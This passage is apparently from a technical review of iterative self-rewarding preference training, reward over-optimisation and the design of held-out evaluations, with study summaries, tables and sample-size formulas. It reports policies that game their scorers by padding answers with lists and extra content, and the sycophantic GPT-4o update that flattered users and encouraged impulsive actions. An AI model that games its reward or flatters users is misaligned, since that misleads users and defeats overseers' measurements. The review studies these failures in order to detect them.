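The gains were smaller in mathematics and reasoning than in areas such as writing and the humanities. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the training mainly helped the model use knowledge it already had. They expected the improvement to level off eventually and left longer runs to later work.

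### Smaller models decline sooner

Wang and colleagues ran the longer experiment on smaller models, mainly versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 with about 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on about 3,400 human-written examples, then had it write five answers to each prompt and trained it with DPO on the best and worst. Many of the prompts came from the training sets of five tests of science, social reasoning and mathematics, with the correct answers removed. The tests have answer keys, so this experiment avoids the problem of one language model grading another's style.

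Prompting these models to act as judges did not work. Llama 3's average accuracy fell from 80.24% to 77.62% in the first self-scored round and to 77.17% in the second. The implicit reward did better at first, so Wang and colleagues used it for their main comparison. The table gives Llama 3's average accuracy on the five tests. The consistency term is their proposed remedy, and the external scorer is a separate reward model that also had access to the correct answers.

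| Preference rounds completed | Plain implicit reward | With consistency term | External scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.24% | 80.24% | 80.24% |
| 1 | 80.99% | 81.72% | 83.09% |
| 2 | 80.71% | 83.37% | 82.12% |
| 3 | 79.32% | 83.65% | |
| 4 | 75.55% | 83.08% | |
| 5 | 68.59% | 82.73% | |

With the plain implicit reward, accuracy peaked after one round, then fell by 0.3, 1.4, 3.8 and 7.0 points in successive rounds. A team that stopped after two rounds would have seen only the 0.3-point drop, which was too small to cause concern or show how quickly the decline would accelerate. By the fifth round, accuracy was lower than at the start on all five tests, and on GSM8K it had dropped from 78.4% to 59.3%.

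Comparing self-scoring with an external scorer helps to show how much of the problem lies in the labels. For Llama 2, two rounds with the external scorer raised average accuracy from 49.35% to 59.35%, while two rounds of plain self-scoring lowered it to 40.08%. Both runs used the same starting model and kind of training, so the 19-point gap comes from the difference in labels. For Llama 3, the gap after two rounds was only 1.4 points. Accuracy fell in the second round even with the external scorer, mainly because of GSM8K, so better labels do not prevent every decline.

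Model size doesn't fully explain when self-scoring fails. Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters also declined under plain self-scoring, from 55.41% to 49.33% after two rounds. By contrast, a Llama 3 base model without earlier chat training fell from 34.52% to 33.62% and then rose to 35.55%. No experiment here repeats the 70-billion-parameter run with the same recipe, so the difference from Yuan and colleagues' result could come from size, model family, the form of self-reward or the amount of judging practice.

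### Using disagreement between rounds as a warning

The consistency term relies on a simple check. Before each round, Wang and colleagues rank the five answers to a prompt twice, once with the current model and once with the model from the previous round. Five answers make ten pairs. If the two rankings put eight pairs in the same order and two in the opposite order, Kendall's τ, a standard measure of agreement between rankings, is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. The consistency rate is

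$$C = \frac{\tau + 1}{2}$$

which gives 0.8, the share of pairs on which the models agree. The method averages C over all prompts and trains on every preference pair in both directions:

$$L = C\, L_{DPO}(\text{original pairs}) + (1 - C)\, L_{DPO}(\text{reversed pairs})$$

Ordinary DPO keeps widening the gap between the chosen and the rejected answer, but the reversed pairs give it a stopping point. At C = 0.8, the loss is lowest when the policy's implicit preference for the chosen answer is 80%, and it rises if training pushes the preference higher. At C = 0.5, the models agree no more than two random rankings would, and the loss is lowest when the policy prefers neither answer.

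Plain self-scoring was unstable by this measure. Llama 3 models from successive rounds ranked 39% and then 46% of pairs in the same order, below the 50% expected by chance. The next round's model would therefore have reversed many of the preferences taught in the round before. With the consistency term, agreement was 73% and then 92%.

Such unstable labels resemble noise more than a steady bias, but noise alone probably doesn't explain a 12-point fall from the peak. In the label-flipping experiment described earlier, three rounds of completely random labels barely changed the policy. Wang and colleagues report agreement under plain self-scoring only for the early rounds, so the labels may have become consistently biased later, when most of the decline occurred.

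A second table in the paper gives the average consistency rate for the method's first preference round as 0.39 instead of 0.73. If 0.39 was the weight used in training, the reversed pairs counted for more than the original ones, yet accuracy still rose by 1.5 points. Better labels would then be unlikely to explain the gain in that round.

Part of the benefit may come from gentler training. When Wang and colleagues cut the weight of the ordinary DPO loss to a quarter, Llama 3 no longer declined, scoring 81.29% after one round and 81.32% after two. A penalty on large changes gave 81.03% and 81.81%. The consistency term still scored about 1.6 points higher than the penalty after two rounds, so it seems to do more than make training gentler.

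The consistency term can't detect errors that both models share. Two successive policies may both rank longer answers higher because one was trained from the other. Wang and colleagues found that at most about 70% of the rankings in their tests were correct, even with the consistency term. When the external scorer supplied the second ranking instead of the previous round's model, Llama 2's accuracy after one round rose from 48.8% to 50.2%, but Llama 3's barely changed (81.7% and 81.6%). An external scorer seems to help most when the policy is weak.

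### A drop in the third self-scored round

In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) started with a 7-billion-parameter chat model, Zephyr, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, both already trained with a round of DPO on labelled preferences. In each further round, they sampled 16 answers per prompt from the policy, paired the answers with the highest and lowest implicit reward, and ran 300 steps of DPO with the reference model reset to the latest policy.

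The researchers added two safeguards. With the plain implicit reward, the chosen answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones, so they subtracted a length penalty just strong enough to make the average lengths nearly equal. They also mixed original preference pairs into each round's data, at a share of half for Zephyr and a tenth for Llama 3. Both safeguards improved results. After one round, the length penalty alone raised Zephyr's length-controlled win rate from 13.3% to 18.9%.

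For comparison, Chen and colleagues also prompted each policy to judge its own answers. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Policy and self-scoring method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, implicit reward | 12.7% | 19.0% | 20.7% | 14.0% |
| Zephyr, prompted judge | 12.7% | 15.4% | 14.1% | 14.0% |
| Llama 3, implicit reward | 18.2% | 25.1% | 27.6% | 20.6% |
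| Llama 3, prompted judge | 18.2% | 20.3% | 21.8% | 16.9% |

The implicit reward gave the better result in both of the first two rounds, but round 3 still erased most of its gain. Llama 3 with a prompted judge ended below its starting point.

Chen and colleagues used the same prompts in every round and suspect that this contributed to the drop. One of their comparisons supports the idea that repetition can do harm even without self-scoring. When they continued ordinary DPO on the original preference pairs, whose labels did not come from the policy, Zephyr's win rate rose to 13.4% after one round and fell to 5.0% after the second. Llama 3 did not decline in the same test, so repetition is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

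Measuring the implicit reward's accuracy in every round would have been a more direct test, but Chen and colleagues measured it only in the first, on 500 pairs of Zephyr's own answers. It agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8% of the pairs, compared with 62.4% for a separate reward model trained on the same data and 65.6% for one trained on 555,000 comparisons. So the implicit reward was a good scorer to begin with. A drop in its accuracy by round 3 would have pointed to the feedback loop, while steady accuracy would have pointed to overtraining on familiar prompts.

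The benchmark was not entirely independent of the training either, because Chen and colleagues chose the strength of the KL penalty and the share of original pairs based on AlpacaEval results. As a check, they tested the same settings on Arena-Hard, where scores also rose over the first two rounds, from 10.2% to 18.5% for Zephyr and from 22.3% to 39.1% for Llama 3. They did not report Arena-Hard scores for the third round.

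Yuan and colleagues' policy was still improving after two self-scored rounds. Chen and colleagues' policies with the implicit reward peaked after two such rounds. Wang and colleagues' Llama 3 model peaked after one, or after three with the consistency term. The rounds differ in size and method, but no run that continued past three rounds kept improving.

### New prompts and an outside judge are not enough

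*Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) compares scoring by implicit reward with scoring by PairRM, a small, fixed reward model. The policy was a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, first trained on 10,000 preference pairs. Each of the four rounds used 5,000 new prompts, so repeated prompts can't explain the results.

To track changes in what the policies favoured, they asked GPT-4o to infer which features made one answer preferable to another. The list of features covered style, tone, harmlessness, background knowledge and informativeness, each with five subcategories, such as conciseness or vividness under style. With both scorers, the mix of features moved steadily away from that of the initial DPO model.

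Their explanation is that a label that marks only which answer is better records the most prominent reason for the preference and loses the others. Suppose people prefer one answer because it is vivid and another because it is concise. If vividness is slightly more common in the data, the policy writes more vivid answers, the scorer rewards them, and later rounds contain fewer concise answers to choose from. This can happen whether the scorer is the policy itself or an outside model.

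Kim and colleagues address this by deciding in advance which features the answers to each prompt should have. They use a classifier to predict the features from the prompt, and adjust the features' overall frequencies to match those in the original human data. They then give the policy a written instruction to favour those features in its answer. If the instruction is too specific, the two answers to a prompt are very similar, so they write two versions of the instruction and use one for each answer.

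The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose by 7.66 points over the supervised model, 2.11 points more than with PairRM and ordinary iterative DPO. Kim and colleagues also report that their method improved harmlessness and honesty over several rounds, while the other iterative methods did not. A team that tracked only the win rate could therefore have missed the lack of progress on safety. But the method relies heavily on outside models, because GPT-4o extracts the features from the human preferences.

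When a policy scores its own outputs, its mistakes affect both the outputs and the labels used to train it. An outside judge breaks this feedback loop, but its labels can still be wrong, and it has the same problems as any other fixed scorer.

### What the theoretical guarantee covers

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, make the strongest theoretical case for self-scoring over many rounds. They study the log-probability reward with a reference that resets every round, the rule that squared the odds in the earlier example. Their central quantity is the policy condition number

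$$\kappa_t = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t(y_t^*(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

where y*_t(x) is the policy's own most likely answer to prompt x. If the policy gives that answer half the time on every prompt, κ is 2. If it spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 answers, κ is 1,000.

A single round can fail if κ is large. Fu and colleagues define failure on a prompt as ending with a probability of at most 50% for the most likely answer. In some such models, choosing the likeliest word at each step does not lead to the likeliest answer overall. They construct a hard case in which, apart from logarithmic factors, the failure rate of any self-rewarding method is at least of the order of

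$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0 \ln|\Pi|}{n}}$$

where κ₀ is the condition number of the starting policy, n is the number of samples and |Π| is the number of models that the training can choose from. A less certain starting policy needs more samples to avoid failure.

Their main result is that repeated rounds overcome this. Each round lowers κ, so the influence of a poor starting policy shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, and the remaining error falls in proportion to 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors. In the example with answers A and B, κ falls from 1.67 to almost 1 as the probability of A rises from 60% to 99.8%, so later rounds start from a policy that favours one answer much more strongly than the initial policy did.

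The guarantee assumes that the exact optimum is among the models that training can reach. It also assumes that, on every prompt and in every round, the policy gives its most likely answer at least some minimum probability and keeps it ahead of the next most likely answer by some minimum margin. Fu and colleagues note that such assumptions are standard in this kind of theory. The assumptions are easier to satisfy in a meaningful way for short answers than for long ones. If a model never gives any next token a probability above 90%, its most likely 20-token answer has a probability of at most 12%, and κ is at least 8. For a 100-token answer, κ is at least about 38,000.

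A more basic limitation is that Fu and colleagues define the "optimal" answer as the one the policy is already most likely to give. Their theorem therefore guarantees that the policy becomes consistent with itself, but not that its answers are true or useful.

Self-consistency can still improve accuracy. Suppose a model chooses between two answers to every question and gives its favoured one 60% of the time. If the favoured answer is right on 70% of questions, overall accuracy is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54%. If each round squares the odds of the favoured answer, accuracy would level off at about 70% after four rounds. On the 30% of questions where the favoured answer is wrong, accuracy would fall from 40% to almost zero.

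This account explains how a policy can improve without outside information, why the gains shrink quickly, and why Yuan and colleagues saw more use of existing knowledge than new ability. Fu and colleagues also cite work from 2025 in which log-probability rewards did better than trained reward models on reasoning tasks. But in this example average accuracy rises to a ceiling and stays there, whereas Wang and colleagues' Llama 3 lost 12 points after its peak. Something beyond increasing certainty must have caused that decline.

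### Reconciling the evidence

Roe and colleagues found in experiments that repeated fine-tuning rarely amplified a model's traits. They describe the process as mostly idempotent, meaning that repeating it changes little. In the DPO experiment described earlier, however, traits kept growing when each cycle built on the last. The labels in that experiment always marked the latest model's answers as preferred, much as an implicit reward gives higher scores to whatever has become more common since the start.

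One difference between the reassuring and the alarming results is whether the training answers were selected by score. If a model trains on a random sample of its own answers, the distribution that best fits the sample is, on average, the one the model already has, so repeated training doesn't push it in a consistent direction. DPO on the best and worst of several answers does, and the changes add up when each round starts from the latest policy. Repeated self-scoring can therefore be harmful even if repeated fine-tuning is generally harmless.

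The studies also cover different outcomes. Fu and colleagues' theorem is about agreement with the policy's own favoured answers, while Roe and colleagues measured traits and Wang and colleagues measured correct answers. A policy could become more consistent and keep its personality while becoming less accurate, without contradicting any of the three studies.

The quality of the starting policy probably also matters. Making a model more certain helps on prompts where its most likely answer is already right and hurts on the rest. A strong model's most likely answer is right more often, which would explain why the 70-billion-parameter policy gained from two rounds while the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 declined from the first. A team can check this before training by sampling several answers to questions with known solutions and counting how often the most common answer is correct. If that share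 is no higher than the accuracy of a single random answer, making the policy more certain through self-scoring is likely to improve accuracy little.

A decisive experiment would run one model for at least five rounds, both with the model scoring its own answers and with a fixed outside judge. It would compare a reference model that is reset each round with one that stays fixed, and all-or-nothing labels with labels that reflect how close the scores were. After every round, it would record accuracy against an answer key and the scorer's accuracy on the policy's newest answers. If overconfident labels are the main cause of the late decline, softer labels should remove most of it. If the cause is growing certainty in wrong answers, softer labels would only delay the decline, which would occur mainly on questions where the starting model already favoured a wrong answer.

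## Choosing measurements that training does not use

A held-out score reveals over-optimisation only if its errors differ from those of the scorer used in training. It can still make the same errors if it shares labels, a base model or written instructions with that scorer. The more the two have in common, the more likely both scores are to rise while the answers get worse.

The table starts with the measurement that usually shares most with the scorer.

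| Held-out measurement | What it shares with the scorer | What it can detect | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same scorer, new prompts | Everything except the prompts | Memorised prompts | Every bias of the scorer | Lowest: minutes of computing |
| Second reward model, other labels | Usually the labellers, their instructions and the pretraining data | Errors learned from one particular batch of labels | Biases of the labellers or the base model | New labels or half the existing ones, plus a training run |
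| Judge from another model family | Often the rubric, and preferences common to language models | Biases peculiar to the scorer's base model or labels | Faults that most language models overlook | Several model calls per prompt |
| Judge without the training rubric | Preferences common to language models | Faults that the rubric leaves out | False claims that the judge also believes | Several model calls per prompt |
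| Tasks with checkable answers | Nothing, unless training includes similar tasks | Lost knowledge or reasoning ability | Flattery, padding and tone | Low per run, but good new tasks are expensive to write |
| Human comparisons | Sometimes the labellers and their instructions | Anything that people notice | Faults that people like or can't spot | Highest, and slowest |

The order is a rule of thumb. Human comparisons come last because they are usually closest to what the developer wants to know, but they belong near the top if the people who labelled the training data also do the testing.

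### Why new prompts are not enough

New prompts show whether the policy has memorised answers to particular prompts, but they don't expose a biased scorer.

Suppose the scorer gives an extra 0.5 points for an unnecessary closing summary, and training raises the share of answers with one from 10% to 60%. The average score on the training prompts rises by 0.25, although no answer has improved. If the share rises as much on new prompts, their average score also rises by 0.25, so comparing the two averages doesn't reveal the over-optimisation.

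This check is still worth running because it takes little compute. Coste and colleagues needed about 700 hours on one A100 GPU to generate 12.5 million answers and score them with two reward models. That is about 0.2 seconds per answer, or seven minutes for 2,000. Their models were small, so a larger policy would take longer.

The new prompts should also resemble real use. Bai and colleagues traced much of the gap between their reward model's predictions and crowdworkers' ratings to the test conversations. In the automatic test, the policy wrote one reply at the end of a conversation generated by other models, whereas crowdworkers held whole conversations with the policies they were comparing. A team that tests only single replies can therefore miss problems that build up over several turns.

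### One dataset, two reward models

In an early example of testing with a second reward model, Bai and colleagues split their preference data in half, trained one reward model on each half, optimised policies with PPO against the first and scored them with the second. They used seven policy sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In one series they trained every policy against a 52-billion-parameter reward model, and in the other they trained each policy against one the same size as the policy.

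The training reward model and a second reward model used for testing gave similar scores at first, but after about 150,000 training samples the training reward model's average score was higher. Larger reward models were harder to exploit. They were also better for testing because they showed larger differences between policies. The second reward model should therefore be at least as large as the training reward model if the budget allows.

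The figure of 150,000 is not a general limit. The policies in this experiment wrote at most 32 tokens per answer, and the point of divergence would probably change with the learning rate, the data and the model. Bai and colleagues also had to make the scores comparable, so they subtracted each reward model's average on the same few thousand held-out samples from its scores.

They did not consider the test conclusive, because both reward models could fail in the same way. The two halves of the data came from the same set of comparisons, so any preference the crowdworkers shared would appear in both.

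If a second reward model shares errors with the one used in training, comparing their scores understates over-optimisation. Suppose the training score has risen by 1.0 points, of which 0.4 is real improvement and 0.6 is error. If the second model shares two thirds of that error, its score rises by 0.8, which is twice the real improvement and only 0.2 less than the rise in the training score. If it shared all of the error, there would be no gap. A gap between two similar reward models is therefore good evidence of over-optimisation, but finding no gap is only weak evidence of safety.

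Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, give another reason why Bai and colleagues' test may understate the problem. Both reward models started from models pretrained on the same text. To measure the effect of shared pretraining, they pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes. Copies of the same size differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times as a reward model, again changing only the seed.

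On ordinary test pairs, all 25 reward models of a given size were almost equally accurate, but two models from different pretraining runs chose different answers as the best of 16 more than half the time. When one reward model picked the best of several answers, others from the same pretraining run also scored its choice too highly, while those from different runs gave it significantly lower scores. This difference remained in the largest models, which had 3 billion parameters. A second reward model should therefore have a different base model as well as different training labels. Similar accuracy on a standard test doesn't show whether two reward models make the same mistakes once a policy has been optimised against one of them.

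Reward models that were pretrained separately still shared some errors. In the preference data for a chat assistant, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After reinforcement learning, lists made up about half the answers from policies trained on three of the five reward models individually, and from a policy trained on all five together. In a summarisation task, training on all five doubled the length of the summaries. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the reward models extrapolate wrongly in the same direction when answers are far from their training examples. Counting lists or characters would have revealed these problems, but adding more reward models of the same kind would not have.

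### A judge from another family

A judge that has never seen the preference data avoids some of these shared errors. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their policies with a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preference data, and with PaLM 2, a separate Google model prompted to choose the better answer. Both rated policies trained on several reward models above those trained on one. However, PaLM 2 revealed more over-optimisation, as its win rates fell when the policy moved further from the starting model. The T5 evaluator made the policies look better, probably because it had learned from the same labels.

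The independent judge also took a lot of computation to run. To cancel out any preference for the first or second answer, Eisenstein and colleagues presented each pair in both orders and sampled eight verdicts for each order. Because this required 16 verdicts per pair, they could use the judge only for policies trained with their largest reward models.

A judge from a different model family can still be unreliable. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that policies trained against one judge could also score highly with stronger judges from other families, even though the researchers found the answers poor when they read them. Someone therefore has to read a sample of the answers, particularly after an unexpectedly large gain in score.

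### When the judge inherits the rubric

Many teams give the scorer a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a good answer to each prompt. A criterion for a medical question might be "lists at least three symptoms". The training score is the total weight of the criteria the answer meets, divided by the total weight of all the criteria. A team that gives the same rubric to its held-out judge can check whether the scorer applied the criteria correctly, but not whether they were the right criteria.

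Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on medical questions, using OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B to apply the rubrics. Three judges from different companies, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then compared the trained model's answers with the original model's on 500 prompts.

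With the rubric, the judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the same three judges preferred the original model on 78.4%. The table gives their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
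| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 (from unrounded ratings) |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The rubrics are a likely explanation. Mahmoud and colleagues classified almost 13,000 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. Only 8.6% rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria they met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Average answer length nearly tripled, from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

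A rubric's author can easily list what an answer should contain, but can't anticipate every way it could be wrong, rambling or misleading. Training against a more accurate scorer, GPT-OSS-120B instead of GPT-4o-mini, roughly halved the fall in overall quality on medical questions and reduced it even more on science questions, but didn't eliminate it.

The size of the reversal depends partly on the judges' instructions. In the "rubric-free" prompt, the researchers still named five qualities, including conciseness, and told the judges to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. This instruction favoured the original model's short answers, so a more neutral prompt might have produced a smaller reversal.

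As answers met more of the criteria for including content, they tended to make more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false barely changed. Longer answers seem to have contained more errors mainly because they made more claims. In medical advice, an extra false claim can do harm even among many true ones, but a reader who wants a thorough answer might accept the extra errors.

On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, the conflict was weaker. The trained model's score rose from 0.21 to 0.31, but the judges without a rubric rated its overall quality 0.24 points lower than the original model's. HealthBench is only partly independent of the training data. Its questions and criteria are different, but 76% of its weight also rewards including content, so it shares some of the same blind spot.

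No people compared the two models' answers, so it is uncertain whether doctors or patients would prefer the original. Mahmoud and colleagues checked the judges against human experts only on applying individual criteria, which is a different task from rating a whole answer. They also ran each training set-up only once, so chance differences between runs could have affected the results. The experiment still clearly shows that replacing the judge but keeping the rubric can leave a serious fault undetected. Judging without the rubric takes only six model calls per prompt, with three judges each seeing the answers in both orders.

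### Answer keys and people

A task with a checkable answer gives a held-out score that does not depend on a judge's preferences. For example, Bai and colleagues tested programming with HumanEval, which runs a model's code to see whether it works. Their preference data contained very little code, so the test could show whether training on conversations had damaged a skill that the scorer barely covered. This training lowered the scores of small models and modestly raised those of large ones.

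A model's score on such a test can fall without any loss of ability. Preference training narrows the range of answers a model gives, so a rigid answer format can become unnatural for it. Bai and colleagues had this problem with a gender-bias test based on completing sentences such as "The CEO was a…". Their trained models were less than a tenth as likely as ordinary language models to finish with a gendered word, so random variation would have dominated the results. They also tried several sampling settings for the programming test, because the best setting for the starting model may not suit the trained one. Before attributing a fall to over-optimisation, a team should read some of the failed answers to see whether the model got the problem wrong or only the format.

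Human comparisons cover much more than an answer key does, but people disagree. Coste and colleagues put typical agreement between annotators at 60 to 75%. If annotators choose independently and are all equally likely to pick the better answer, each picks it only about 72 to 85% of the time. Collecting more comparisons averages out this noise, but not a bias that most annotators share.

Results also depend on who compares the answers. On one set of comparisons, Bai and colleagues' largest reward model agreed with Anthropic's researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. Subject experts may judge the same answers differently from a team's usual annotators, so they are useful as a held-out check.

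### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed review.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial by itself, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought the user ratings had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because people sometimes favour agreeable answers.

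Before releasing the update, OpenAI tested its mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and the results generally looked good. A small number of users who tried it also seemed to like it. But none of the evaluations required for release tracked sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called that decision wrong.

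The user test involved real people and new conversations, but its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that OpenAI had just added to training. If users reward flattery with a thumbs-up, a more flattering model scores higher in both training and the test. The mathematics and coding tests did not share this bias, but they could not have detected flattery.

The ratings also covered too short a period. OpenAI admitted in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A rating given straight after an answer can't record whether the user later regretted following the advice.

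These accounts show that a team can run many evaluations, get good results and still not measure the behaviour that its new reward encourages. They come from OpenAI itself and contain no test results, so outsiders can't check how much each change contributed. They also don't establish that the model got worse over repeated rounds. OpenAI has since said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let behavioural problems block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and user tests look good.

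### A minimum set

Four kinds of measurement would cover most of these failures: a broad measure of quality, a separate measure for each suspected bias, a task with checkable answers, and a sample of outputs judged by people.

For the broad measure, a judge from another model family can compare the latest policy with both the previous round's policy and the starting model. The team should show the judge each pair in both orders and withhold the training rubric. They should also break the results down by prompt type, because an average can hide opposite problems. At one stage, Bai and colleagues' policies gave exaggerated replies to anything sensitive, for example recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. When the researchers separated the scores, they concluded they had over-optimised for harmlessness while probably still under-optimising for helpfulness.

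Measures of particular biases can be simple. A script can measure length by counting characters, and formatting by looking for bullet points or headings. To test for flattery, a team can ask the model for feedback on the same essay twice, saying once that the user wrote it and once that a stranger did, and record how much the praise differs. The team can also test for flattery by asking factual questions with and without a wrong opinion from the user, and counting how often the model changes its answer to match that opinion.

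The answers in the scorer's training data provide a useful baseline for these counts. If 8% of them are lists and the policy now writes lists half the time, the scorer is ranking answers unlike most of those it learned from. Longer or better-organised answers may be an improvement, but the shift is a reason to examine the broad measure and the human sample more closely.

Before a round, a team can find some of the features that training may exaggerate by checking how the chosen answers differ from the rejected ones. This check would have revealed the 1,031-character difference in length in Chen and colleagues' self-scored pairs. It would have missed the lists in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment, because they were equally common in preferred and rejected answers. The team therefore also has to track the policy's own answers.

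The checkable task should test an ability that matters to users but the preference training doesn't target. *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* used school mathematics for this, and accuracy fell even though a penalty kept answer length under control. If training includes mathematics problems with an answer key, the team needs a different task.

The best judges for the human sample are people who did not label the training data and who work from different instructions. Besides choosing the better answer, they should hold some complete conversations with the model and describe anything that seems odd. Eisenstein and colleagues found the excess lists and other habits by looking for them manually, and OpenAI's testers noticed something was wrong without a metric for it. Most of the sample should be random, to give a fair estimate of average quality. The rest can come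 from prompts where the training score and the broad measure disagree, since faults are easier to find there.

The set of held-out measurements has to change when the reward does. If a team adds its flattery test to the reward, the policy will learn to pass that test, and the test results will become another training score. The team then needs a new flattery test, preferably with different prompts and a different way of detecting flattery.

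## How large a held-out set must be and how often it can be reused

A held-out score can miss a real fall in quality if the set has too few prompts. The score also becomes less reliable each time a team uses it to choose between checkpoints, prompts or training settings, because the highest score is usually partly luck.

### The error in a win rate

If a policy wins a share p of n comparisons on independent prompts, the standard error of its win rate is

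$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If the true win rate is 50%, a held-out set of 2,000 prompts gives a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points. About 95% of samples of this size would give a win rate within 2.2 points of the true one.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for choosing n in advance. For a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time and detects a real fall of size Δ 80% of the time, the one-sided version is

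$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2\, V}{\Delta^2}$$

where V is the variance of the score from prompt to prompt. For a 2-point fall from 50%, V is 0.25 and n is about 3,900. Miller's own version looks for changes in either direction, which replaces 1.645 with 1.96 and raises n to about 4,900.

The figure of 3,900 assumes a fixed baseline, as in a direct comparison between the latest policy and the previous one, where equal quality means a win rate of exactly 50%. If the team compares each policy with a third model on separate prompts, both win rates contain error. The variance doubles, and the team needs about 7,700 prompts for each policy.

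The table shows the smallest fall in win rate, in percentage points, that a held-out set of each size would detect 80% of the time when win rates are near 50%. The first two rows use the sizes of Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval.

| Prompts | Standard error | Fall from a fixed 50% | Fall between two independent win rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.2 | 5.6 | 7.9 |
| 805 | 1.8 | 4.4 | 6.2 |
| 2,000 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
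| 4,000 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 16,000 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

With 2,000 prompts, a team would miss a real 2-point fall 44% of the time, so finding no significant fall is weak evidence that quality has not dropped.

Small falls matter because over-optimisation starts slowly. In the earlier example of eight rounds against a fixed scorer, round 4 lowered quality by 0.09 standard deviations. If quality is normally distributed and the judge is always right, the new policy would win 47.5% of comparisons with the old one, and detecting this difference from 50% takes about 2,400 prompts. If a quarter of the judge's verdicts were wrong at random, the difference would halve and detecting it would take four times as many prompts.

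### Shared prompts, ties and repeated verdicts

Scoring both policies on the same prompts usually reduces the number needed. Prompts that are hard for one policy tend to be hard for the other, so much of the variation cancels in the difference. If the two sets of scores have correlation ρ, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\rho\, SE_A\, SE_B}$$

With a correlation of 0.5, the variance halves and the number of prompts needed drops from 7,700 back to 3,900. Miller's formula gives this halving, but his worked example reduces the variance by only a third, so his estimate of 969 questions for detecting a 3-point difference should be about 730. For plain wins and losses, the number needed depends on how often the two policies get different results on the same prompt. It is 3,900 if they differ on 25% of prompts and about 1,500 if they differ on 10%.

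Ties also reduce the variance. If a tie counts as half a win and the other verdicts split evenly, V is (1 − t)/4, where t is the share of ties. With 24% ties, detecting a 2-point fall takes about 2,900 prompts. The formula with p(1 − p) then overstates the standard error, which is better calculated as the standard deviation of the actual scores divided by √n. Counting ties as half gives Gorbatovski and colleagues' model a win rate of 53.8% against ordinary DPO on 500 prompts, with a standard error of 1.9 points. The 95% interval is 50.0% to 57.6%, so chance could just about explain the advantage.

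Sixteen judge verdicts on one prompt are not 16 independent observations, so the team should average them into one score per prompt before calculating the standard error. Calling the judge again on the same answers averages out only the judge's randomness, whereas sampling new answers also averages out the policy's. In one of Miller's examples, sampling four answers per question instead of one halves the variance, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. With 2,000 prompts and four answers each, the standard error in that example is 0.8 points, and treating the 8,000 results as independent would understate it as 0.6.

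Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature to make the policy's answers less random, because doing so changes the behaviour being tested and can increase the variation between questions.

Related prompts cause the same problem as repeated verdicts. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. When Miller accounted for the shared passages, the standard error for an Anthropic model rose from 0.44 to 1.34, about what 1,000 independent questions would give. If several test prompts come from one conversation, the team should treat that conversation as a single unit. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluations, includes standard routines for such data.

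*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small, which would make the true errors 1.7 to 2.5 times the reported ones. The paper's method includes a useful check that compares two samples of answers from the same model. The win rate should be close to 50%, and if it varies across repeated checks by more than the standard error predicts, the standard error is too small.

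### How choosing a checkpoint inflates its score

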